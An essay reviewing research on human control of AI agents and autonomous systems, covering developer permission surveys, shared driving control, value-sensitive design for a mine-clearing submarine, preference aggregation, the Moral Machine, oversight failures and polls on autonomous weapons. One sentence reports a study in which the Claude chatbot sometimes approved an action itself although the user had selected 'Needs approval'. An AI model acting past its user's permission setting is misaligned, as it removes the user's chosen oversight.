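*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities. For testing, 53% gave agents a lot of autonomy, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The study of American workers also found that tasks explained little of the variation in how much automation people wanted.

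The 2.1% may understate how much context matters. If one developer trusts agents with testing but not documentation, and another does the opposite, the averages for the two activities could be identical. The remaining 70.3% includes such differences, along with measurement error. All 11 activities also belong to software development, so the survey can't show how the same people would treat an agent that handles their money or health.

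Whether people grant an agent permission seems to depend more on the particular action than on the general activity. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access to files than other permissions, while 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data. Most (82.2%) were also more likely to grant permission when the agent ran in an isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects.

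These are still self-reports, and they don't always show more care where the stakes are higher. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier use might otherwise have explained it, because people who use agents more may hear about more problems and also approve more.

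Anthropic also found less human involvement in harder tasks among businesses and developers who build on its models. A human was involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This doesn't mean that people supervise risky work less, because complexity doesn't determine risk. Deleting a file, for example, is simple but can be harmful. Complex tasks also have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. A Claude model estimated both complexity and human involvement, and it tended to overestimate involvement.

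### Asking for a say and then saying yes

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared people's rules for an agent with their later decisions. The 113 participants had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second had a model review them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

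Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Yet 148 of the 245 unrequested actions in that group went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them when asked. The group's blocking rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's.

Choosing "ask" means only that someone wants to decide case by case, so not using that control doesn't necessarily contradict wanting it. Some participants may have liked an action that nobody had requested, such as a useful extra email. Others may have approved too quickly because no real money or private data was at risk. Choosing "ask" also requires less commitment than choosing "never", so the rules may partly reflect indecision.

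### Two ways to share a steering wheel

In a car, control can change hands within a second. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, recruited among students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. In a simulator, they overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept its own speed, and drivers controlled only the steering, in two modes:

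- In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation can both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver keeps correcting the car.
- In *traded control*, the automation gives way when the driver applies more than a small force, and gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped for over a second.

Each driver completed four trials in each mode. In every trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The researchers measured reaction time, steering force and how close the car came to a collision. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible, among other things.

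Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with traded control, applied less peak force and kept a larger safety margin. They also seemed to feel more in control, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. Their sense of responsibility was high in both modes and did not differ significantly, perhaps because the instructions told them to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how reactions were measured. With shared control, a reaction began when the driver's force opposed the automation's, but with traded control it began when the driver took over the steering.

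George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and feelings, but the links were weak and only one was confirmed: drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed against each other more. The car followed a fixed path and couldn't adapt, so the feeling of being understood came from how well that path happened to suit each driver. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control once the researchers accounted for the mode. They suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. With only 24 drivers, the study could easily have missed other links, but a feeling of control is clearly not enough to show that someone can prevent a crash.

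The experiment is also weak evidence of how much control people want. The drivers didn't choose the modes, and the automation failed in every trial, so they never drove a car that was better than they were at avoiding crashes. They also drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials, too little time to form habits. To learn how experience changes preferences, researchers could survey passengers before their first ride in a driverless taxi and again some months later. These passengers can't take the wheel, so they exercise control mainly by deciding whether to ride, and those who dislike the first ride may never take another.

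### Choices that usage records miss

People who distrust agents may not use them, so usage records mostly reflect the preferences of people willing to try them. Users can also choose only among the settings a company offers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that ChatGPT's agent mode required approval for every action covered by its permission rules, with no way to turn this off. Its logs would show frequent approval even if every user disliked being asked. The same study found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, when the user had selected "Needs approval", so its logs would not always match the user's chosen setting.

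Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures because the underlying conversations are private. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells the agent and argues in the same study that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. SWE-chat makes the low rate of interruption more credible, but it can't confirm how often users turn on automatic approval.

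Usage records also leave out people who are affected by a system but don't operate it. When an agent sends an email, the log records whether its user approved, but not whether the recipient wanted a human to read it first. The simulated motorcyclist had more at stake than the driver, and a real one would have had no say in how the car shared control. People living under an armed drone don't choose its settings, and a prisoner can't switch to a parole board that uses less AI. We therefore have no record of public choices about weapons and public decisions comparable to the coding logs, so surveys and deliberation remain the main evidence of what the public wants.

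### Comparing behaviour with stated preferences

Both behaviour and surveys indicate that many people want an agent to do much of the work but want to be able to step in. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical code. Respondents in surveys about everyday agents described similar arrangements.

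What people say they want and what they do differ most clearly on prior approval. Most respondents to the Global Dialogues survey wanted an agent to ask before acting on matters such as money or health, while heavy users of Claude Code turned off all approval in over 40% of their sessions. But a programmer can test code and often undo a change, whereas a bank transfer may be final. The same person could want an agent to ask before moving her money but not before editing her code, so the difference may reflect context rather than a failure to act on stated preferences.

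When people say one thing and do another, neither is automatically their truer preference. Survey respondents don't have to approve every step, so their answers may not reflect how tiring that is. Behaviour does reflect it, but it also reflects deadlines, habits and settings nobody bothered to change. Someone who approves a request without reading it on a busy afternoon may still be right, by her own standards, to think she should have read it.

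A fairer comparison would have the same people use two arrangements for several weeks each, such as approving every action themselves and having actions approved automatically with a stop button available. Researchers would randomize the order, then ask everyone to choose which arrangement to keep, with no default. Participants would also say why they chose it and whether they would want the same arrangement for an agent that acts on somebody else.

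## Using public preferences to set control requirements

If a survey finds that people want "more human control" of a submarine, engineers still need to know when the submarine must wait, who can let it continue, and what it should do if nobody answers. Value-sensitive design is meant to turn public values into instructions like these. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it for computer systems, and others have since applied it to health care, energy meters and weapons. It considers both direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it, such as a diver near a mine.

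### From a value to a requirement

*Translating Values into Design Requirements* (van de Poel, 2013) set out a *values hierarchy* with three levels. For the submarine, they might be:

- **Value:** the safety of divers.
- **Norm:** the submarine must not detonate a mine if the blast could hurt a diver.
- **Design requirement:** it must get an operator's approval unless its sonar has ruled out divers within 500 metres.

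Before translating a value into requirements, designers have to decide what it means. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of privacy in a health app. The app should collect as little data as possible if privacy means secrecy, but let users choose who sees what if it means control over their data. "Human control" is just as ambiguous, since people may want it to prevent mistakes or to make someone answerable for them.

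Designers can also start with a requirement and ask what it is for. This would have helped with the Australian drone's video recordings, which the researchers included for accountability but many participants wanted for checking targets. Checking targets requires a sharp picture, while accountability requires recordings that nobody can alter and a record of who launched the drone.

No level can be deduced from the one above. For example, "the safety of divers" does not imply 500 metres. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, instead describes the steps as translation. Little research explains how to do this. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a systematic review that found only two studies on translating abstract values into concrete requirements. Some values may have no technical equivalent, and others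 conflict, as *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) points out.

### Why one overall figure is not enough

Suppose a poll finds that 70% of people think a human should approve the submarine's detonations. The invented figures below show two populations that would produce this result.

| | Approval wanted near divers | Approval wanted in empty water | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
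| Population A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Population B | 95% | 45% | 70% |

In population A, a single rule for all waters has the same support everywhere. In population B, nearly everyone wants approval near divers, but most people don't want it in empty water. A designer who knows only each population's average preference would build the same submarine for both.

The average also depends on which situations the researchers include. If they asked population B about three kinds of empty water and one place with divers, average support would fall to 57.5% without anyone changing their mind. Even 95% support for requiring approval near divers doesn't determine how long the submarine should wait for an answer.

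### Control that follows the conditions

Dutch engineers originally planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, with a dam. Fishermen, water-sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected because the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts how the engineers instead designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protects the land and keeps the water salty.

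Human control of the submarine could depend on conditions in a similar way.

| Condition | What the submarine does | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified empty water, sensors working | Clears mines alone and records each detonation | Continues |
| Divers may be near, sensors working | Asks an operator before each detonation | Waits |
| Sensors degraded, in any water | Stops clearing mines and reports the fault | Stays stopped |

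With degraded sensors, asking for permission would add little, because the operator would be looking at the same poor sonar image.

The difficult word in the table is "verified", since a clear scan doesn't prove that nobody is there. Let p be the chance that a diver is nearby before the scan, and m the chance that the sonar misses a diver who is there. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a diver is nearby after a clear scan is

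P(diver | clear scan) = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

The numbers below are invented.

| | p | m | Chance of a diver after a clear scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote water, good sonar | 0.001 | 0.05 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Busy harbour, good sonar | 0.1 | 0.05 | About 1 in 180 |
| Remote water, degraded sonar | 0.001 | 0.5 | About 1 in 2,000 |

Suppose the public would accept detonations without approval only if this chance is below 1 in 10,000. The submarine could then work alone in remote water with good sonar, but not in the harbour or in remote water once its sonar has deteriorated. The operator would see "no diver detected" in all three cases.

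Public preferences can inform the limit of 1 in 10,000, because it is a judgement about acceptable risk, but a survey of the public cannot supply the values of p and m, which are facts about divers and sonar.

| Decision | What public preferences can inform | What needs engineering evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the submarine works alone | How small the risk to divers must be | How often divers are present and how often the sonar misses them |
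| When it asks | Whether people want approval, a veto or a boundary | Whether operators can judge the image, and how fast they reply |
| When it stops | How much delay in clearing mines is acceptable | How reliably the submarine detects its own faults |

Few people have a view on a probability like 1 in 10,000, so researchers would do better to describe consequences. They could ask, for instance, whether people would rather reopen a shipping lane in two days or wait ten days to lower the risk to divers. The law limits how designers may use the answers.

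Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement for driverless cars in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*. They specify conditions for the car to start, continue and stop deciding alone, each with a required level of confidence. In their example, a car on a highway balances emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, and its driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control, with a fallback manoeuvre ready in case the handover fails.

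The 20% is the driver's preference, but engineers have to determine whether the predictions the car makes with 85% confidence come true 85% of the time. Rakow and colleagues describe a framework rather than a tested car, and they acknowledge that developing a full network of such conditions remains an open problem.

Engineers also have to measure how much human work a given level of reliability requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can therefore need different amounts of supervision to meet the same public demand.

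### Whose preference becomes the setting

People disagree about how much control they want even in a single situation. If the four positions on the Australian submarine's control slider are numbered 0 to 3, the average choice was about 0.76, which rounds to 1. A requirement set at 1 would suit the majority, who chose that position, but not the people who wanted no added control or more than one step of it.

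An average can be much less representative than this. Suppose 40 of 100 people choose position 0, 15 choose position 1, 10 choose position 2 and 35 choose position 3.

| Rule | Result | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 1.4, which rounds to position 1 | Only 15 people chose it |
| Majority choice | No position has a majority, and 0 is the most popular | Choosing 0 gives no control to 60 people who wanted some |
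| Minimum guarantee, here position 2 | At least position 2 for everyone | 55 people get more control than they wanted |
| User-set options | Each person gets their own position | Impossible for a machine that people share |

Averaging also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although the numbers are only labels. Majority choice doesn't need that assumption, but its result can depend on the voting method. If these 100 people voted on two positions at a time and always preferred the one nearer their own, position 1 would beat every other position. So a designer could claim popular support for either 0 or 1.

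The level of a minimum guarantee needn't come from counting votes. Van de Poel describes designs that must reach a threshold for each important value, and a related method that avoids any feature some stakeholders strongly oppose. Either could protect the divers, whom everyone else would easily outvote. Van de Poel also warns that negotiated compromises can reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people and future generations. A guarantee also has drawbacks, since somebody has to pay the operators and mines stay in the water longer.

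Letting users set the level of control suits systems whose mistakes mainly affect the user. Someone might let an agent choose her flights but make it ask before paying, as participants in the industry forum on agents wanted for riskier tasks. But it would be unfair to a diver if the submarine's owner could switch off approval to save time. Many systems could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing a minimum level of human control wherever other people could get hurt and letting users choose whether to add more.

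### Hypothetical answers and mistaken beliefs

Most survey respondents have never supervised a submarine. Some may form an opinion only when they read the question, so different wording might have produced a different opinion. These are good reasons not to copy a survey result straight into a specification. But designers who ignore the public have to guess what people would accept, and those guesses are also hypothetical.

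Researchers can find out which answers are stable by asking again a few weeks later with different wording. If most people want human approval near divers under every wording, a first design can reasonably include it. If support for a 500-metre limit disappears when the survey also offers 300 and 700 metres, designers shouldn't use the survey to set the distance. Designers can then build a prototype of the preferred arrangement and let people try it.

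Respondents may also misunderstand the machine. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, warn that people who get no description of autonomous weapons may picture the Terminator. A briefing helps, but designers can also ask about outcomes instead of mechanisms. Someone who wrongly believes that sonar never misses a diver is a poor judge of whether the submarine needs an operator, but her view of how much risk a diver should face can still be useful.

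### Popular and permissible

A third objection is moral. Van de Poel notes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but this does not make discrimination valuable. Designers therefore need to examine the reasons behind a preference as well as count how many people share it.

The best-known attempt to collect public judgements for machines is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, covers almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

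In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including some of the Moral Machine researchers, used the data for *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They modelled the choices of 1.3 million people, averaged the models, and used the result to choose between crash outcomes. They presented this as a proof of concept. As is often a problem with averaging, the combined model may match few of the people in it.

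Critics objected to both the questions and the use of the answers. Visitors to the website had to choose who would die and couldn't say that the car should ignore age or gender. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people the option of treating lives equally, most took it. The visitors were also volunteers, many of them young, educated men. A year before the results appeared, a German government ethics commission had ruled out distinctions by age or gender in unavoidable accidents, regardless of their popularity.

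Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, partly because people may reject machines whose ethics they find offensive, but did not propose that cars should simply follow majority opinion. Public preferences about human control can sensibly be used the same way. If most people object to a permissible design, the designer has a reason to look for another. She must still protect foreign divers near a submarine, even if most people wouldn't mind it working alone there.

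### When the human misses the error

Even if the public wants a human supervisor, that supervisor may not notice when something is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green argues that oversight rules create a false sense of security and shift blame for flawed algorithms from the agencies that adopt them to the staff who operate them.

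The problem persists in newer systems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

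Participants readily found a fault when a failed check pointed to it. Their alertness may fade quickly after a failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is a weak estimate because it comes from only six people. Participants did better in the second half of the study, perhaps because they had seen the results of their earlier work or because they had more practice.

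In three experiments that a human and several AI agents ran together at an X-ray facility, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by one group of agents, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). Other agents also corrected errors and may have reached some first, so these shares depend on more than the human's skill.

Poor oversight is not inevitable, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. An approval button would meet only the first, by letting the submarine's operator stop a detonation. The operator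 would also have to know enough to recognise a dangerous one, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job well.

Faas and colleagues held workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. An operator who has to approve hundreds of detonations might have the same experience.

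Before relying on an operator, engineers could show her recorded scans with and without divers and count how many divers she misses. If she misses most of them, requiring her approval would follow the wording of the public's request without protecting the divers. A boundary around the diving area might protect them better. Some people would still want a human to approve each detonation for its own sake. Designers could provide this, but they shouldn't present it as a safety measure.

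Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and let the public review the proposal and decide whether to reject it. Public preferences would then affect both whether an agency uses a system and how closely people supervise it.

### Polls as evidence of public conscience

Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the *Martens Clause*, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention, to give public opinion a legal role. Under a later version, in the second additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people in cases that existing law doesn't cover remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". The campaigners argue that machines that choose human targets are such a case and that widespread opposition shows what the public conscience requires. In an Ipsos poll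 published in 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed using these weapons in war.

Millar and Moon agree that public opinion should inform the debate but note that legal scholars dispute how to apply the clause. They also show that a poll can easily measure the wrong thing. In 2012, a Washington Post and ABC News poll asked about using drones against terrorist suspects, and the newspaper reported that Americans love drones. But respondents could have answered as they did because they wanted the suspects dead, without having any view on drones.

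Researchers disagree about whether survey questions about autonomous weapons should name a use. The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about the weapons in general and let them explain their answers. Michael Horowitz objected that people then imagine film robots, and he added situations to his questions, such as protecting American troops. Carpenter replied that these situations presented only the weapons' advantages. Millar and Moon mostly prefer questions that describe the technology without naming a use, because mentioning terrorists or endangered soldiers can provoke anger that affects the answer.

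That preference makes sense if the question is whether such weapons should exist. But a designer deciding how much control a particular weapon needs must consider how it will be used.

Context-dependent results weaken the campaigners' claim that public conscience condemns every autonomous weapon. In the nine-country military survey, people endorsed the principle of human control over life and death, but in most countries they still rated an autonomous defence system somewhat favourably. Campaigners can reply that a firmly held principle is better evidence of people's conscience than their rating of one brief example. They can also argue that a weapon accepted for use at sea may later be used over a town, so only a general ban would prevent the uses people reject.

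The same results also provide only limited support for autonomous weapons. In the American drone experiment, majority support depended on the drone being safer for civilians, so it doesn't count as support for a real drone until someone shows that the drone is safer for civilians where it will fly. Majority support also doesn't show that people who still preferred a human pilot are morally mistaken. The results are more consistent with banning some uses and requiring human control of others than with unrestricted use, but they can't settle whether a general ban would be wiser.

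Polls may also have little effect on what armed forces build. *Rethinking participatory technology assessment in security governance* finds that formal public participation in this field is rarely more than symbolic, because of secrecy and unequal power. Its main example of real influence is a protest by Google employees, after which the company gave up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

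### What a designer should record

If a designer bases a requirement on public preferences, other people need a record that lets them check how she did it and notice when the requirement is out of date. Here is an invented record for the submarine.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Context | Clearing mines in a harbour where divers work on weekdays, with a radio link that fails about once an hour |
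| Wording | The full question, the description of the submarine, and every option with its cost |
| Reasons | Most people who wanted approval feared for the divers, and some thought a person should always decide |
| Minority views | 12% wanted no detonations at all while the harbour is open, including most of the divers |
| Date for asking again | In two years, or earlier if the sonar changes or someone is hurt |

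The record should list the reasons separately from the percentages, because better sonar could remove the fear for the divers' safety but not the wish for a person to decide. The minority entry shows that the people at greatest risk disagreed with everyone else, which a combined total would have hidden.

Van de Poel recommends monitoring a technology after its release, partly because the importance and meaning of values can change. Preferences can shift too, as they did between the two Swiss surveys. A submarine may stay in service for decades, so its designers should make the conditions under which it asks a human or stops easy to change without rebuilding it.
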